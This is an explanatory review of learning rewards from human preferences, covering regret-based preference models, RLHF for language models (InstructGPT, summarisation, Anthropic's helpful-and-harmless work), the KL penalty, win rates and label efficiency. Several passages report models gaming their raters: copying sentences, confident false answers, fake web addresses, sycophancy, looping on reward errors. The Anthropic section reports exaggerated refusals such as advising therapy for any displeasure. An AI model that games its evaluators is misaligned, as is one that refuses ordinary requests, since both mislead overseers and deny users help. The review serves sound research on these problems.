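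Suppose a task subtracts 1 point for every step until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, although most viewers would surely pick the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part in the task, the formula is

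regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the return that the best policy would collect from a state.

| Clip | V(start) | Rewards in clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

If the Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead of summed reward, with lower regret counting as better, it gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip. Regret is closely related to the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain ratings of the virtual dog, but it compares an action with the best behaviour rather than with the agent's usual behaviour.

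The distinction also matters when luck is involved. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chances, and a safe action earns 0. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, so it is worth taking. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average and the safe action would be better. But a person who always prefers the clip with more points would say in both cases that winning is better than playing safe, and playing safe is better than losing. These answers can't show whether the agent should gamble, however many are collected. A person who judges the decision instead of the outcome would prefer the gamble in the first case, even when it lost, and the safe action in the second. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, while comparisons based on summed reward may not. The summed-reward model does better if people are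 somewhat inconsistent, because how often they waver indicates how close two clips are in total reward.

To find out how people actually judge, the researchers recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game. A van loses $1 for each square of ordinary road, earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. Participants drove the van themselves, then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

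The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%, so much of what people did remained unexplained. A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People's choices still varied with where the clips began and ended, which should not happen if they only add up rewards.

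The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, reward functions learned through the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than those learned through the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. In this game, the summed-reward model's wrong assumption mainly reduced label efficiency. That result somewhat favors the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, its van drove worse than one moving at random.

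### What the model learns if people judge by regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method worked even if people judge by regret. An algorithm that assumes people judge by summed reward looks for numbers whose sums predict their choices. If the choices come from regret, the algorithm learns each action's advantage relative to the best policy instead of its reward. This advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

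An agent that treats these advantages as rewards still learns the right behaviour. They are the same rewards that Ng and colleagues' potential-based shaping produces with the ideal potential. In small grid worlds with simulated preferences, agents learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward.

In practice, the learned numbers contain errors. If the best action in a state comes out at +0.1 instead of zero, an agent that can return to that state may keep returning to collect the reward, as in the cake-baking example. If the best action comes out at −0.1 everywhere, the agent may end the episode as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with choosing the action with the highest number. The two approaches gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the bias towards or away from ending the episode correctly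 predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Making all episodes equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem.

The reinterpretation also affects whether the learned objective still works when the environment changes. If a road closes, a true reward for reaching a destination still applies, but advantages may steer the agent wrongly because they describe which turns were best before the closure.

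### Instructions to the judges

The 2017 contractors may not have judged as Knox and colleagues' participants did. The contractors' instructions said, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and told them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which in effect meant judging by summed reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that when the screen showed either summed reward or regret beside each clip, people's choices moved towards that quantity, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a similar effect, but training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because participants were tired by then. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects. Ibarz and colleagues told their judges to consider only what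 was visible in the clip, but the judges still favoured agents that seemed to be heading somewhere useful.

Regret also assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be, which is doubtful in a difficult game. Other models make different assumptions about what viewers expect to happen next. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts, people add the rewards in a clip to those they anticipate from its final state. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people understand how the agent's current policy would continue, rather than how a perfect one would.

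The simulated teacher in the 2017 experiments only added up the true rewards in each clip, exactly as the learning algorithm assumed, so its results can't show how much harm the assumption does with real people. One way to avoid the problem is to compare whole runs. If two runs start in the same place, continue to the end and involve no luck, the one with the higher summed reward always has the lower regret. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests its algorithm with simulated preferences over whole runs. Real people would need much longer to watch whole runs than clips, and a single judgement on a long run gives the reward model little information about which moments mattered.

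## Language models trained on human preferences and judged by people

A year after the 2017 experiments, three of the same researchers and several colleagues proposed reward learning as a general way to make AI systems do what people want. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note that games come with scores, while useful tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not. They define the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In their proposal, a reward model learns the goal from the user's feedback, and an agent separately learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

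TAMER's trainers had to foresee which actions would cause trouble later, but with a reward model the user judges only outcomes. The agent has to find the actions that lead to good ones, so it could become better at the task than the person who trained it.

Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. Evaluation is certainly easier for some puzzles, such as finding a round trip that visits every point on a network exactly once. Finding one can take a computer a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question, however, may take as much work as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that people usually want an explanation too, which is easier to check than to write. That reply is weaker if explanations can contain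 errors that users won't notice.

For outcomes that people can't judge unaided, the researchers proposed recursive reward modelling, in which simpler agents help the user evaluate more capable ones. Before training an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user would train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters' development. It was an open question whether errors would accumulate from one stage to the next. The researchers presented all this as a research direction that might fail, and deliberately didn't address whose preferences an agent should follow.

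### Turning a text predictor into an assistant

Language models became the main test of this approach. A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's large 2020 model, to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas.

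The usual way of turning such a model into an assistant has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people choose the best or rank them. A reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in 2017.
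3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

In the last step, the language model is the policy and each token is an action. The reward comes only when the answer is complete, so people judge whole answers rather than clips from the middle. Practice costs much less than human labour because the model only needs to write more text.

### The penalty for drifting

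A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have compared. Reinforcement learning can take the language model far from such text, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, training maximises the average of this quantity over the model's answers y:

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current model has moved from the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

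The policy that does best on this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by a constant, Z, to make the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the resulting policy π*, the objective can be written as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

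Suppose the starting model gives a particular answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than any other.

| β | Odds of the answer multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 99.9% |

With β at 0.5 and a score of zero for all other answers, leaving the model unchanged yields an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty. Always giving the favoured answer yields a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. Giving it 45% of the time yields an average reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total of 0.25, which is the highest possible.

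The formula only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. But a very rare answer can become very common. If β is 0.05, an answer that the starting model would give once in a million attempts, with the same 1-point advantage, ends up with a probability of 99.8%.

Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

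### Models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Labellers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four outputs. The model first had to continue book passages in a "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive" style. After training on about 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

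These results depended partly on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Its effect was clear when a coding error reversed the reward but the model still stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it fluently in response to any passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

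They then trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each. Labellers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying because the models were mostly copying, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers even preferred the output of a program that just copied the first three sentences to the trained model's summaries, in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

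Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements supported by the source. For a model trained to imitate reference summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so the model had learned an easy way to satisfy them.

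Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers saved time by mainly checking whether a summary copied its source. They called it "perilous" to have the same people train and evaluate a model. A high score shows that the model has learned what those people reward, which may differ from what the researchers care about.

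### Closer supervision of the labellers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve label quality. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. They also collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, which made it easier to catch bad labels.

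A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human references 61% of the time. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate reference summaries, 43% of the time. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the references about 65% of the time.

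The new labellers also judged copying differently. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its reference summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. The two studies selected posts differently and set different length limits, but the change in how researchers instructed and supervised the labellers probably explains much of the reversal. On news articles, the 2020 labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these judgements themselves. So the 2019 labellers may have been right about the news summaries.

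The study doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of human time than demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their imitation models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had already written under their own posts.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to the wide range of requests its customers sent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3. About 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings,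 and 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning.

The InstructGPT researchers evaluated each model mainly by how often labellers preferred its answers to those of a baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations. By this measure, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples of following instructions, so part of its disadvantage came from how it was prompted. Labellers also preferred the full-size InstructGPT to the baseline about 73% of the time, which suggests that the rankings and reinforcement learning improved the model beyond what demonstrations alone achieved.

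InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension, completing everyday descriptions and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance from aligning a model an "alignment tax". They wanted to avoid it because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models that are more capable. They reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. This removed the loss on the HellaSwag test, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising the penalty for drifting did not fully restore the reading scores and greatly lowered the reward.

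Most of the evidence suggested that InstructGPT was more accurate than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Labellers could check this fairly reliably because they could read the text. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats falsehoods. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the headline comparison, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though labellers liked its answers much more.

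The instructions given to labellers also shaped the answers in unintended ways. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can accurately predict it, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

### Helpful and harmless answers

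Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, and left harder decisions about refusals for later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, directly examined the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two sets of comparisons, mostly using models with 52 billion parameters. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

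A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which they would find more helpful. Refusing is a good reply to someone planning a robbery but a bad one to someone who wants a recipe, so a model trained on only one kind of request misjudges replies to the other. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to predict both preferences, and larger ones did so more easily.

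Reinforcement learning upset this balance. Many early versions responded to anything slightly sensitive with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy if they expressed any displeasure. Refusing takes little skill, so the model quickly learned to score near the maximum for harmlessness while it still had much to learn about being helpful.

Bai and colleagues thought their own procedure had made this worse. Because crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, their conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained few examples of very good responses to harmful requests, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, reports that the model trained on both goals was significantly more harmless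 than the one trained on helpfulness alone. The follow-up replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with an AI system's.

These experiments show that the model had no single preference to learn. The researchers had to decide how much weight to give each goal because they could not determine this from the comparisons.

After training on human feedback, small models did worse on standard language tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on nearly all of them. The larger models also got better at writing Python, although the feedback contained hardly any code. That gain was modest, and giving the original coding model a prompt with a couple of worked examples produced slightly better results than the training did.

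### What a win rate measures

The main results of all four studies are win rates, the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's output to another's. Each win rate is specific to the raters, their instructions and the prompts used. A win rate of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were correct, or that the model was 85% better.

A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. Suppose a new model gives a slightly clearer answer to 85 of 100 medical questions and a dangerous answer to the other 15. The new model still wins 85% of the comparisons if raters spot the danger every time, and it may win more if they miss it.

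The choice of prompts also matters. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT nearly 80% of the time over versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. Only about 18% of their requests were for classifying text or answering questions, which are common tasks in academic collections because they are the easiest to score automatically.

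People often disagreed about which answer was better, as the table shows. "Chance" is the agreement that random choices would produce.

| Study | Who compared answers | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (Reddit summaries) | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers | 73% | 50% |
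| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 50% |

Ziegler and colleagues give the figure as 38% in an appendix but 46% in their main text. Some disagreement between people is unavoidable, since Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. But when researchers and crowdworkers agree on 63% of comparisons, a model can do well with the crowdworkers and still fall short of what the researchers wanted.

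Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. They came from the same hiring companies, though they did not take the screening test, and judged the same kinds of answers, so they may have shared some habits with the original group.

Bai and colleagues found signs of such habits. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers often preferred replies that contained web addresses, even ones that did not work. In one test the researchers wrote, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward models scored a confident answer with several false details much higher than an admission of ignorance. If raters also prefer answers that flatter their own opinions, training can produce sycophancy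 while raising the win rate.

The four studies included some checks that didn't depend on overall preference, such as Ziegler's count of accurate summaries and InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA. These checks covered only parts of what the researchers wanted, and no independent score could measure the quality of a whole answer.

### Alignment or better use of existing capability

Researchers disagree about whether these results show progress on alignment or just better use of what language models could already do. Both descriptions fit InstructGPT. Under Leike and colleagues' definition, a model that writes the story a user asked for is better aligned than one that replies with more ideas for stories. But training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, and the model probably learned few new facts from so little extra training. The training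 seems mainly to have made existing knowledge easier to use, which a company also needs to do to sell a product.

Bai and colleagues suggested a way to tell whether training has taught a model new skills or only narrowed its choice among existing behaviours. In their experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model for much of training, so a model with four times the divergence had gained about twice as much reward. They proposed that while this pattern holds, training only concentrates the model on things it could already do, though they called the question subtle and "perhaps ill-defined". The distinction is hard to define because, under the penalised formula, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 99.8% only shifts weight among existing possibilities, but any user would say that the model had learned something.

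### Christiano's defence and the commercial objection

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments and worked on OpenAI's early language-model studies, argues that the research was worth doing even though it solved only basic problems. He recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. Much of the earlier alignment work was needed only if they were right. Showing that a manageable number of labels was enough therefore helped researchers decide which problems to work on, and this sample efficiency was part of Christiano's case for using human feedback to align AI at all.

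He also argued that researchers could learn more about the method's failures by building it than by speculating about them. More ambitious proposals, including recursive reward modelling, use the same components, he said. He expected simple versions of RLHF to have problems when people can't judge the consequences of a system's actions, and he did not claim that every improvement in RLHF is progress on alignment.

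Critics replied that the research had mainly sped up commercial AI. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared the chatbot's effect to that of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

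Christiano thought that ChatGPT's success owed more to its conversational design and ease of use than to RLHF, and that people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The discussion also included rough estimates, based on other guesses, of how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up progress towards human-level AI. One estimate was one to four weeks, and another was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

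The main disagreement was about how well developers could have done without reinforcement learning. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed to two OpenAI models that came close to a natural experiment. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the difference in quality was modest, while one user had found the earlier model's dialogues unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better. The two models may have had different pre-training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

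Another comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose aggressive replies to users caused a scandal in early 2023. It argued that Sydney showed how badly a product could go without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. The general point is still reasonable, because two models may do about equally well on ordinary requests but very differently when users try to provoke them, and only the second difference may decide whether a company can release a model.

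InstructGPT's better-controlled evidence favours the critics on this point, since labellers clearly preferred the full method to demonstrations alone. But the full method also used more human data. Spending the same money on better demonstrations would have been a fairer test of Christiano's claim, but Stiennon and colleagues had already found such an experiment too expensive for summaries.

Some critics also thought the defence was self-defeating, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. He replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a different way. That is a good reply, but it applies to harms as well as benefits, so his case depends on safety researchers having gained more from the earlier start than commercial developers did.

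### How much a small amount of tuning changes

If human feedback mainly helps a model use what it already knows, then a small amount of tuning should produce much of the change. In 2018, Leike and colleagues similarly suggested that an agent that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback to understand what its user wanted.

A stronger claim, which later researchers called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues supported this by training a pre-trained model to follow instructions well with 1,000 examples. In 2024, others showed that a carefully designed prompt could make a pre-trained model follow instructions without changing its parameters. Critics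 replied that on many tasks, models keep improving with far more tuning than Zhou and colleagues used.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by isolating the shallow part of what alignment had changed and adding only that to the original model. This was enough to make the model safe and remove toxic language in the study's tests, so the hypothesis was roughly right about the behaviour that people most associate with alignment. It was wrong about school mathematics and TruthfulQA, where the model improved but remained worse than the fully aligned version.

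Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using different measures. They propose one that covers examples, parameter changes and prompts alike:

C(T at score δ, given θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model θ

The program includes whatever a developer adds to the model. If the developer fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples, the program's length is the size of the compressed examples plus a short training script. If the developer writes a prompt, the program's length is the size of the compressed prompt and script. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the length of the shortest one they found for each level of performance.

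They tested three models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. Pre-training made strong performance possible, but getting the best results from a model that had only been pre-trained usually took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, which includes learning from demonstrations and feedback, much shorter programs reached the same level.

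This is good evidence that later training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, and it helps explain why both sides of the argument could find support. It doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because post-training now includes much else. The tasks also test whether a model can do something, not whether it does what people would want but haven't specified. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that training "adapts" a model to a task rather than "aligns" it, to prevent confusion with research on AI safety.

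A short program also doesn't mean that little human work went into it. The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it. A company might collect 50,000 human comparisons to discover which style of answer people prefer, then describe that style in a prompt of a few hundred words. The prompt would take up only a few kilobytes, but the company couldn't have written it without the comparisons.

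## How many human labels preference training needs

The 50,000 comparisons in that example would be expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as small, and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model. In 2017, when an Atari agent's labels cost about $36, Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. At the newer prices, efficiency has become a research goal again. TAMER's trainers gave a great deal of feedback so that the agent would need less practice, but a language model can practise at little expense, so researchers now try to reduce the number of labels and the time people spend judging the model.

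### Saving labels in control tasks

Some of the techniques come from simulated robots. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced the number of comparisons in two ways. An untrained robot twitches at random, and a person who sees two clips of twitching has little to choose between. The PEBBLE robot therefore practises alone first, with a reward for getting into positions unlike its earlier ones:

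reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states)

A robot gets little reward for staying on its back and more for rolling over or standing up. By the time the person starts judging, the clips differ enough in behaviour to be worth comparing.

The second saving comes from reusing stored actions, which PEBBLE can do because it learns off-policy, as HIL-SERL does. But each stored action carries a reward from an older version of the reward model. If the old model gave standing up 0.2 and the latest human labels raise that to 0.9, the stored 0.2 is misleading. PEBBLE therefore rescores all stored actions whenever the reward model changes.

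On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. The PEBBLE researchers then acted as trainers and taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano's team had used 900. They also used 200 comparisons to correct a two-legged robot that had earned top scores under a hand-written reward by walking on one leg. As in 2017, the trainers knew the algorithm and judged the results by eye.

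### Teachers that make mistakes

The simulated teacher in those tests never made an error. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of tests, in which each teacher is imperfect in one way.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Mistake | As the oracle, but wrong 10% of the time |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often errs on close pairs |
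| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips earn about the same |

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did fairly well with the oracle and with teachers that skipped questions or called ties. Both often did poorly with teachers that made mistakes or chose stochastically. On a four-legged robot, a teacher that skipped questions or called ties was more useful than the oracle, which always picked a winner. Softening the labels to allow for errors helped only slightly.

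In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, random errors at a similar rate did little harm. The number of labels may explain part of the difference. Their agents had 6,800 comparisons, while the walking robots in B-Pref had at most 2,000. Random errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many similar comparisons. If three answers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. With very few labels, a wrong one is less likely to be offset by correct ones. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so the comparison can't show how much the number of labels mattered.

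Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, argue that methods designed to need fewer labels handle inaccurate labels poorly and can collapse. They tested PEBBLE with 100 simulated annotators, each with its own degree of randomness and short-sightedness and an error rate of up to 20%. Their method keeps predicted rewards within a narrow range, which limits how far contradictory answers can shift them, and gives more weight to the most confident of several reward models. They report that this restored PEBBLE's performance on all their tasks. However, all 100 annotators judged by the same true reward and differed only in their errors, so it made sense to average their answers.

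### When comparisons are almost as good as rewards

A comparison contains less information than a numerical reward, so one might expect an agent to need much more practice when it learns from comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that under certain assumptions it needs no more. They put an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

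1. The agent completes a run and requests its reward.
2. The interface keeps a list of every reward function that fits people's answers so far. If these functions nearly agree about the run, it returns their value and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, people compare the run many times with one fixed reference run. The share of answers in its favour gives its reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, 73% means that the run is worth 1 more than the reference.
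4. The interface removes the reward functions that don't fit the new answers.

The agent then needs as many trials as it would with the true reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of human comparisons is at most proportional to

d² / (α²g²)

Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and g is the error in the reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The formula does not include the amount of practice, so an agent that must practise ten times as long doesn't need ten times as many labels.

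The guarantee holds only if the true reward is on the original list and the researchers know exactly how reward differences affect choices. The factor 1/α² can also be enormous. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it is about 26 if the rewards of two runs differ by at most 1, but about 485 million if they can differ by 10. When one run is far better, almost everyone chooses it, and near-unanimous answers give little idea of how much better it is. Wang and colleagues also proved that, as in the gamble example, comparisons may never identify the best policy if people always choose the run with the higher reward. The repeated comparisons in step 3 are also difficult in practice, because a person who sees the same pair a hundred times will probably remember her first answer.

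### Why a fixed set of comparisons may not be enough

In this scheme, people judge new runs as the agent produces them. Many developers instead collect all their comparisons from the starting model, then train on that fixed set. Researchers call this offline training. It fails where the set lacks coverage, meaning it has no comparisons involving some of the answers that matter.

Suppose a model gives the best answer to a question once in a million attempts. If raters compare 20,000 pairs of its answers to that question, they have a 96% chance of never seeing the best one. The reward model must then estimate that answer's value from other answers. If the estimate is too low, training won't make the answer more common, and if the estimate for some bad unseen answer is too high, training may make that answer common. More comparisons of the usual answers may not correct either mistake. The 2017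 Pong agents whose labels all came from early play had the same problem.

Online training collects new comparisons as the model changes, but it still needs a way to find good answers that the model rarely gives. A standard approach, called optimism, is to assume that an uncertain option is as good as the evidence allows and try it. The algorithm then learns whether the option is good.

Comparisons complicate this approach because they reveal only differences between answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, in which A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. An earlier optimistic algorithm, VPO, measures uncertainty against a fixed baseline, which here is mostly A. If A doesn't come up in the first comparison, B and C both look promising because nobody knows how they compare with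 A. VPO therefore keeps producing B and C for people to compare with each other, which reveals nothing about A.

Li and Yan proved that, with at least 16% probability, VPO stays stuck for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If r is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and about 240 million when β is 0.05. Comparing each new answer with one from the starting model doesn't solve the problem either. If the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so people's choices don't show which of the new answers is best.

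Their own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. The standard of comparison improves along with the model, so the choices stay informative. Li and Yan measure the algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which the policies it uses over T comparisons fall short of the best one. (This is a different quantity from the regret of a clip in Knox and colleagues' work.) Up to a constant, their bound is

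regret ≤ (τ + κ^β × T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, r and log T

A is the number of possible answers. The theorem assumes that when people prefer one answer to another by odds of at least τ, the starting model does not favour the worse answer by a factor of more than κ. It also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that rewards are bounded, and that there is a single question with a finite list of answers.

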